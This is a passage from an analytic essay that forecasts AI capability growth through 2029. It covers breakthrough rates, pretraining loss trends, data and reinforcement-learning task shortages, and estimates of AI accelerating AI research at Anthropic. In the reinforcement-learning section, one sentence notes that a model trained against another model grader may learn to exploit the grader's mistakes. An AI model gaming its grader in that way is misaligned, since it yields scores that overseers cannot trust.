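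Including the transformer more than doubles the expected gain, and the transformer's own gain depends on the scale at which researchers measure it. Using the 7.9-fold gain from small-scale experiments instead of the extrapolated 352-fold gain would lower the expected gain in the third row from 1.2 to 0.7. Even if everyone agreed on the list, the rate would be very uncertain because it is estimated from three events. Its 95% interval runs from 0.06 to 0.88 jumps a year, so the chance of at least one jump by the end of 2029 could be from 17% to 93%.

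The delay between discovering a method and releasing a model that uses it has little net effect on the forecast if discoveries arrive at a steady rate. If a laboratory needs a year to turn a discovery into a released model, a discovery made in 2029 comes too late for the forecast, but one made in 2026 and kept secret will appear in 2027. These effects cancel out, so a forecaster who dates past jumps by the first strong models to use the methods behind them needs no further correction. Someone inside a laboratory can forecast more accurately because they know which methods are waiting for release.

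### Counting a breakthrough twice, or extending it forever

Growth rates fitted to past data already include the effect of past breakthroughs. For example, the halving times of six to eight months collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* average over years with and without breakthroughs. A forecaster who adds breakthroughs to such a rate at their past frequency therefore counts their effect twice.

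This mistake can be large. Gundlach and colleagues report a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for about 1,300-fold. The rest is 2.6-fold over eleven years, or 9% a year. The table compares, in orders of magnitude, three ways of projecting these figures over three years.

| Projection | Steady growth | Expected jumps | Total |
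|---|---|---|---|
| Full past trend | 0.96 | none added | 0.96 |
| Trend without the two jumps, plus new jumps | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Full past trend, plus new jumps | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.81 |

The last row shows the mistake. The other two rows have the same average but very different spreads. At a rate of two jumps in eleven years, the chance of no jump in the next three is 58%, and without one, efficiency would grow only 1.3-fold. The 9% figure leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, so it is too low to use in a real forecast. A forecaster who can't remove past jumps from a trend can keep the full trend and add the simulated jumps minus their expected total. This widens the range without raising the average.

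The opposite mistake is to treat a one-time gain as a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and also gains 6 points once from a new method. In the six months around that gain it rises 13.5 points, a rate of 27 a year. A forecaster who extends that rate over the next three years would predict a gain of 81 points, but the index would gain 45.

### Reasoning models

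In Kaplan's December 2026 data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. The models in each group had learned to predict text about equally well, so most of the improvement, including the gain from reasoning models, must have come after pretraining.

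Epoch AI notes that developers expanded both reinforcement learning and inference compute within a few months, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. The dates don't match exactly either, since progress on Epoch's index sped up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Part of the Claude gain also came early, when Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning mode, scored three points more than its predecessor.

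It is also unclear how much of the gain was a jump and how much was a faster rate. Epoch's best-fitting pair of lines includes both. The individual scores suggest that the jump was important. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 eleven months later. That rise of about 12 points a year is faster than the 8 a year before April 2024 but slower than the 15 a year that Epoch found afterwards. If a line starts before the jump and ends after it, part of the jump is counted as slope. But each score is uncertain by about three points, so a steady 15 points a year is still possible.

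There is reason to expect some of the faster growth to end. While reinforcement learning uses only a small part of training compute, a laboratory can expand it much faster than its total compute. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total, unless the laboratory moves even more compute from pretraining. Better training tasks and algorithms could keep the returns rising after that, but the gain from moving compute would be over.

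Companies may also have made the same jump at different times. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that only OpenAI's models began to improve visibly faster in 2024. Anthropic's did in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. The entry suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both changes, with Anthropic benefiting later. If so, the list of past jumps should include it once, even though the whole field can seem to have accelerated twice because the best model in the world came from OpenAI after the first change and from Anthropic after the second. The evidence is thin, because Anthropic has released few models since its change.

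### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The second case concerns pretraining itself. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next in a test text, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

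In work for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how they fit the trend. On the central fit, loss fell as much in nine months at the new rate as in five years at the old one.

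Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68–0.70. When OpenAI reaches the middle of that range depends on whether the fast rate lasts. The middle row of the table uses the average rate over the roughly three and a half years between GPT-4 and the 0.76 model.

| Rate of fall per year | Period it comes from | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 2022 to early 2026 | 3.2 years |
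| 0.043 | GPT-4 to the 0.76 model | 1.6 years |
| 0.156 | Since February 2026 | 5 months |

The fastest rate can't continue indefinitely, because it would bring the loss to zero in about five years, and even a perfect model can't predict every choice a programmer makes. But it could last long enough to matter for a three-year forecast. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

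The middle rate fits an explanation that gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers the leading one, though not definitely true. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had used for its last successful pretraining run. On this account, it fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and then trained several larger models in quick succession. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are about five or six months apart, which leaves time for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

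The loss figures offer some support. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI's main models to a loss the company had already reached with GPT-4.5. Later models fell well below that level, so this recovery can't explain the whole change.

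Anthropic had no pause like OpenAI's, yet its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their slopes aren't directly comparable. Still, the smaller change at a company that hadn't stalled suggests that delay explains a good part of OpenAI's sevenfold figure, but delay doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster.

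The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. The test set is small and consists of OpenAI's own code, and recent models have trained more heavily on code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the system that divides text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. With longer fragments, a model makes fewer predictions but each one is harder, which raises the average loss. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, progress between 2023 and 2024 would look too slow and the ratio between the two slopes would be too high. The fall in 2026 would still be real if the later models share a tokenizer.

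Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly tests the worry about code. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other data. All of the text dated from after the models' training data ended, and Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and using one kind rather than another hardly changed the main result. That makes it less likely that code alone produced OpenAI's curve. However, none of the 19 models is OpenAI's, and individual datasets within each kind sometimes gave different results.

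Ivanov's main result is that capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss, as in the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies to closed models.

### Why the indexes show no matching break

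If pretraining suddenly improved several times as fast, capability scores should have sped up too, but neither Epoch's index nor MCI, METR's own capability index, shows a break in early 2026. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more of it before they answer. Both indexes let a model write a great deal, so their scores depend on both abilities. OpenAI's models appear to have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

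METR hypothesizes in a note that OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 because its models made better use of long answers, while their loss barely changed. Under this hypothesis, pretraining contributed much more in 2026, and better use of long answers presumably contributed less. Overall progress could then have been steady while its sources changed. METR's notes go through less review than its reports. Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing old and new models at the same answer length. If it is right, the newer models should do much better than the older ones when both have to answer briefly.

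The trend in a capability index already includes whatever the fall in loss has contributed, so a forecast based on the index should not add a separate jump for it. The fall does make a long slowdown in the trend somewhat less likely, because it shows that pretraining can still supply large gains when gains from other methods slow, as in Ge and colleagues' staggered S-curves.

### Claude Mythos Preview

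Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a chart that Mythos Preview scored roughly 161 and Opus 4.6 roughly 153 on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on where they assume the new trend begins. If it begins at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Over three years, the two new slopes would add 86 and 202 points. If Mythos Preview was instead a single jump to about 6 points above an unchanged trend, the three-year gain would be 53 points.

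*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers four explanations:

- **Chance or catching up.** One score has little effect on a trend, and Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months.
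- **General skills.** The model may have learned to plan and to correct its errors in a way that helps with tasks of any length, in which case progress would keep accelerating.
- **AI assistance.** Earlier models may have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

According to the essay, the first two explanations are the most plausible. Anthropic gives a partly different account. It attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that AI had not helped significantly, but Anthropic keeps the details secret. Both human research and a larger run could have contributed, since a new method may have made the larger run worthwhile. Whether Mythos Preview was above trend also depends on the index. It was about on trend when outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, although the conversion is disputed.

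Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later, was only about one point above the old trend. That result fits a gain specific to the larger model. It is only weak evidence against AI assistance, because Mythos Preview probably arrived too late to help much with Opus 4.7.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) adds later models by redrawing a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic that also covers unreleased models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the scores well. METR had rejected a jump with no change in slope. The 1.63 figure is rough because dprkay left out the smaller Sonnet models and had to guess one unreleased model's family. Over three years, this fit implies a gain of about 83 points, including the jump.

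*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also extrapolated the fastest growth. If the time horizon doubled every month from an estimated 87 hours in April, it would reach about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years, by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely and expected Mythos Preview to be an outlier. In November, GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was only about one working week. The horizons are based on different tasks, so the comparison is imprecise, but that can't explain a gap of more than 200-fold.

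### Signs that tell a jump from a faster rate

After a jump, new models stay a constant distance above the old trend, whereas that distance keeps growing if the rate has changed. The measurement error on the index determines how soon an analyst can tell which has happened. Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro is about 7 points wide, so the table shows how long a faster trend takes to get 7 points above an old trend of 15 points a year, counting from the first model after the jump.

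| New slope compared with the old one | Extra gain per year | Time to add 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 15 points | 6 months |
| 1.63× | 9.5 points | 9 months |
| 1.25× | 3.8 points | 22 months |

Several models released close together can shorten these times by averaging out part of the error. A 25% change would still take well over a year to confirm, even though it adds 11 points over three years, about nine months of progress at the old rate.

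One earlier sign is the price of a new model, which is public on the day of its release. A fivefold increase suggests that size contributed to the gain. Another is the next model of ordinary size, which usually follows within three to six months. If it matches the larger model at the old price, the laboratory has found a better method or learned to transfer the gain to smaller models. If it returns to the old trend, as Opus 4.7 did, the extra size was probably the main cause of the gain.

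A plot of loss against training compute, which Raschka would like OpenAI to publish, could settle the question for pretraining at once. If each new model fell further below the old curve, better methods or data would still be adding gains. Without that plot, outsiders have to wait for more models. Loss would fall by only 0.01 in the next six months at the slow rate in OpenAI's series, compared with 0.08 at the fast rate, so two or three releases measured on the same test set should distinguish the two rates.

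A method takes longer to spread to other companies. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, about a year passed between OpenAI's acceleration and Anthropic's. While a method spreads, the field's average can keep speeding up even though each company gains only once. An analyst should therefore fit each company's models separately before concluding that the field has a new growth rate.

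## Judging whether data will run short

More compute makes a model better only if there is enough good material to train it on. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times as much compute trains a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. A projection in which the largest training run grows 125-fold by the end of 2029 therefore assumes about eleven times as much text. Paying people to write the extra text is unrealistic. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

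### How much public text exists

That calculation comes from Epoch AI's study *Will we run out of data?* In the first version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text averaging 0.8 English words). In the revised version, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised the estimate to 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate rose because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and papers do, and that a model can go through the same text several times with little harm, not because the web had grown thirtyfold in two years.

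The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average amount of text on a page. This gives 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10–40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on the usable text repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. If 20% is good enough, for example, about 100 trillion tokens remain, equivalent to 300 to 500 trillion with repetition.

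The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, while the stock of text grows by at most 10% a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of compute and concluded that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), most likely in 2028, and would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. They assumed developers would use about 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for a given training budget. Many developers use more, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and with a hundred times as many, only until 2025.

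### How the forecast stands in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading researchers have declared high-quality text exhausted, while disclosed training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens. Both can be true if the best text has been used up and a lot of mediocre text remains. The leading laboratories no longer publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders must infer it from compute.

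At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, Vladimir Nesov's guess for a larger Claude model, needs about 71 trillion tokens, a quarter of the central estimate of the stock of text. The early end of the 2026–2032 range therefore looks unlikely, but the later years remain plausible. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, so a shortage of text had evidently not stopped progress by then.

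New human text may be arriving more slowly than the forecast assumed. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. The limit also varies by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). If that share applies to tokens, the stock of Chinese text is under 7 trillion tokens before filtering.

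### Tenfold compute with no new text

Running out of text would not stop progress at once, because a developer could still train a larger model on the same data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the Chinchilla rule, provides a way to estimate the effect:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the amount of training data, here in tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

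Training a model with a trillion parameters (N) on 20 trillion tokens of text (D) takes about 6 × N × D operations, or 1.2 × 10^26. The size term is 0.032 and the data term is 0.028, so the loss is 0.061 above its minimum. If compute grows tenfold but the text doesn't grow, the developer can make the model ten times larger, which lowers the size term to 0.015 but leaves the data term at 0.028, for a total of 0.043. If the text could have grown along with the model, the total would have been 0.040. The developer still gets 87% of the improvement, as much as a sevenfold increase in compute would give with enough text.

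The next increases bring much less.

| Growth in compute | Loss above minimum, text grows too | Loss above minimum, text fixed | Equivalent growth in compute with enough text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.040 | 0.043 | 7× |
| 100× | 0.027 | 0.035 | 22× |
| 1,000× | 0.018 | 0.031 | 41× |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.028 | about 70× |

Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation for a fixed 300 trillion tokens and found that the gains level off at the equivalent of about 100-fold growth.

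The result depends on the constants: with the original ones, the first tenfold increase would achieve 63% of the improvement instead of 87%. Both sets come from models with up to about 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the example. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the advice on balancing model size and text, but that is an easier test than predicting loss when the two are far out of balance. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which model size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, its errors were less than half as large when it extrapolated to larger models or more data.

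### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to repeat the text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repetition is worth. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarize the value of repetition as

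effective text = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

where U is the amount of unique text and R the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text and 16 passes about 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Mixing in computer code also helped, doubling the effective amount of text even on tests of ordinary language.

In this formula, more repetition never does harm. In practice, a model eventually starts to memorize its training text and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so larger models overfit sooner. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute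 budget, the best choice under the older formula was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes. Under the new formula it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one (lower is better). Lovelace and colleagues also cut the penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's weights towards zero during training.

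A laboratory with plenty of chips but little text can get more out of that text by changing how it trains. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach. Repeating the text and enlarging the model in the usual way gave a loss of 3.75. Weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual lowered the estimated limit to 3.43, and averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but an ensemble of five models they actually trained already matched the usual method with 3.75 times as much text. They then trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

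The gain was larger on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that continued training on 4 billion tokens slightly outscored a single model trained on the full 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. Part of this gain came from better training settings, since the single model used another team's settings.

The main experiments used one hundred-thousandth as much text as the worked example. Kim and colleagues found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a method whose benefit grows with model size. Nobody has published a test near frontier scale. If a fivefold gain held at that scale, the same text would support about 25 times as much compute, because the text a run needs grows with the square root of its compute.

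### Synthetic, private and multimodal data

OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year, but training new models on such text could lead to model collapse. In experiments that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models, and the text became more uniform and less realistic. Rare kinds of text disappear first, because each model underrepresents them and the next one is trained on that output.

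The main reply is that collapse happens when synthetic text replaces human text, whereas a real developer can keep the human text and add to it. Later studies found no collapse when the human text was kept. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on a mixture of real text and the output of a model of the same size, and the new model clearly outperformed the one that generated the text. Developers can therefore avoid collapse, and it is unlikely to cause a slowdown, although they now have to filter more AI text out of what they collect from the web.

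Even when synthetic text doesn't cause model collapse, Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining. Mixing synthetic and real text can speed up training five- to tenfold, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real text alone. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well mainly when they were small or had a narrow purpose.

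Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also violate users' privacy, and competing companies control different parts of the text. Licensing text, as Amazon did with the New York Times in 2025, is more realistic but adds quality more than quantity. Images amount to roughly 300 trillion tokens and video to roughly 1,350 trillion, which Villalobos and colleagues consider too little to prevent a shortage.

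### Tasks for reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text already contains the answers the model learns to predict, but for reinforcement learning the developer needs tasks and a reliable way to grade the model's attempts. The tasks also have to be of the right difficulty. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a task, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Tasks that were useful for training one model can be too easy for the next.

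Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that people spent decades building the web for other reasons before anyone trained a language model on it. There is no comparable public stock of tasks for posttraining, so someone has to make them.

In mathematics and programming, much of this work can be automated. A program can check millions of answers by comparing them with the correct ones or running code against tests. Developers can also generate new problems automatically. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. A legal strategy or a research plan is much harder to grade. Experts need hours to judge one and may disagree, and the outcome may take months to appear. If the developer uses another model as the grader, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues note that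 most evidence for the benefits of reasoning methods comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the gains will carry over to other kinds of tasks.

Prices are a rough guide to how scarce good tasks are. According to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, a record of real user behaviour sells for 1,000–3,000 yuan, and one complex work task with every step and tool call sells for about 10,000 yuan. Ten thousand such tasks would cost about 100 million yuan, or $14 million. Bengio and colleagues put the compute for a frontier training run at roughly $500 million, so laboratories could afford many more tasks.

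Good data is harder to buy than large amounts of data. 虎嗅网 describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors, leaving the people who did the work with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Buyers now train models with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Some suppliers also sell material derived from the same sources as well-known benchmarks, and training on it raises a model's scores more than its ability.

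Supply is still growing quickly. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI, which sells expert-made datasets, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year. For a cancer hospital in New York, clinical experts wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, and software applied them at scale. The experts also labeled 3,200 records themselves as a check. The resulting model was 93% accurate. This approach produces more labeled data from the same amount of expert time when experts can write down what makes an answer right, which is least often possible for open-ended work.

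### Entering data in the forecast

A simulation can include a limit on text that affects only some of its runs. Each simulation run draws a growth rate for compute and a size for the stock of text, then compares the text needed with the text available. Data has no effect unless the text runs out, after which further growth in compute adds less effective compute, as in the worked example. The table starts from a training run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations at the end of 2026 and shows the effective compute lost by the end of 2029, in orders of magnitude. Over that period, the largest training run grows 18-fold if it keeps a constant share of installed compute and 125-fold if it grows fivefold a year.

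| Growth of the largest run | Text needed (trillion tokens) | Loss with a stock of 1,000 trillion | Loss with 300 trillion | Loss with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18× | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 125× | 790 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Even the largest loss is small compared with the range for algorithmic efficiency over the same period, 0.9 to 5.1 orders of magnitude. A shortage of general text is therefore unlikely to determine a three-year forecast, though it could matter more in the 2030s. Developers who use more tokens per parameter would reach the limit sooner, but they could go back to larger models, which cost more to run.

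Data shortages for particular skills could matter more than an overall shortage. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) models the common case in which one kind of data is plentiful and others are scarce. It cites evidence that good text in one language can partly replace missing text in another, so forecasters shouldn't treat the data for each skill as a completely separate supply.

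There is no stock of reinforcement learning tasks to measure, so the forecaster has to estimate the probability of a shortage. Suppose a skill would otherwise gain 45 points in three years, and a shortage of tasks would halve that gain. With a 10% chance of a shortage in programming and a 50% chance in legal work, the expected gains are 43 and 34 points. As with the compute scenarios, the forecast for legal work should show both possible outcomes, 22.5 and 45, as well as the average. The draws for different skills should be correlated, because a better method of automatic grading would relieve several shortages at once. If a scarcity of good tasks has already slowed a skill's past trend, the forecaster should lower the forecast further only to account for the shortage getting worse.

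Forecasters can easily count better data twice, because many estimates of algorithmic efficiency, such as Epoch AI's tenfold a year, already include it. If 0.4 of that yearly order of magnitude comes from better filtering and synthetic text, a forecaster who adds a separate gain for better data at the same rate would overstate effective compute by 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16, after three years. Methods that save data through better algorithms, like those of Kim and colleagues, can be counted twice in the same way. The figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repeating data. A forecaster whose efficiency rate includes better data should let data affect the result only by lowering that rate in runs where the improvements stop. If the rate excludes data, as in retraining experiments on a fixed dataset, better data needs its own term.

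## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

A shortage of data would slow progress, but AI that helps with AI research speeds it up, and its effect could grow during the three years of the forecast. Better models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better models. The growth rate then depends on how capable the models already are:

growth of ability per year = r × s

Here r is the pace researchers would reach without AI's help, and s is the speed-up the current models provide. If s stays constant, ability rises in a straight line, but more steeply than it would without AI's help. If s rises with ability, the line bends upwards, and a small error in estimating how quickly s rises can become a very large error in the forecast of ability by the end of 2029.

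*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback into three steps. A higher score on a capability index brings more research labor, because the models can do more of the work. More labor brings more research effort overall, unless researchers have to wait for computing power to run experiments. More effort raises the score again, although each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A weakness at any step can keep progress from accelerating.

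### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had people inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time posts. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

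The main published measurement is the slope of AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, but it covers only well-specified tasks.

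METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

A forecaster needs the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, because only that part feeds back into AI research. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same share of METR's outer values gives factors of 1.2 and 2.4. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its part would be a factor of 1.4.

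Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In April it said the speed-up from AI was well short of a doubling. In the public version of its August report, it said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version had a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

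### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Outsiders can't check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. The unredacted text contains some support for other causes. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest, and that a third favored a non-AI explanation whose details are redacted.

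The slope is also estimated from few models. dprkay's alternative fit has a jump at Claude Mythos Preview and then a slope 1.63 times the old one. On that fit, if AI caused 80% of the change in slope, its part would be about 1.5 instead of 1.7. Mowshowitz replies that a jump with no lasting acceleration fits the public models but not the unreleased ones, and adding those raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, the added points are not fully independent. Two share release dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models.

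When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A forecast of the best model from any company should give the lower figure substantial weight, especially since neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026.

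Nostalgebraist suggests that reinforcement learning sped up progress first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which also casts doubt on how much AI contributed. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's similar one. METR's interviews and private data are evidence against this explanation, but the published scores alone can't rule it out.

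### Surveys, code and experiments

Staff surveys suggest a larger effect than the index does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees put their speed-up from AI at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later, in spring 2026. By November, informal estimates had reached about 12 times.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer. METR (2026) also criticized a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, because it had a small sample, leading framing and coarse answer options, and because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Answers can depend heavily on how the question is framed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually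 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "4 times" as AI being as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. An employee who finishes four times as many coding tasks may answer "4" without meaning that. Redwood Research thought a fourfold speed-up in its sense was very unlikely at the time.

Experiments have become biased towards underestimating the speed-up. When METR (2026) repeated its study, developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, since they might have to work without it. Lower pay also affected who joined, and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The results suggested a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low.

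Code output avoids asking people for their opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimated what it means for research as a whole:

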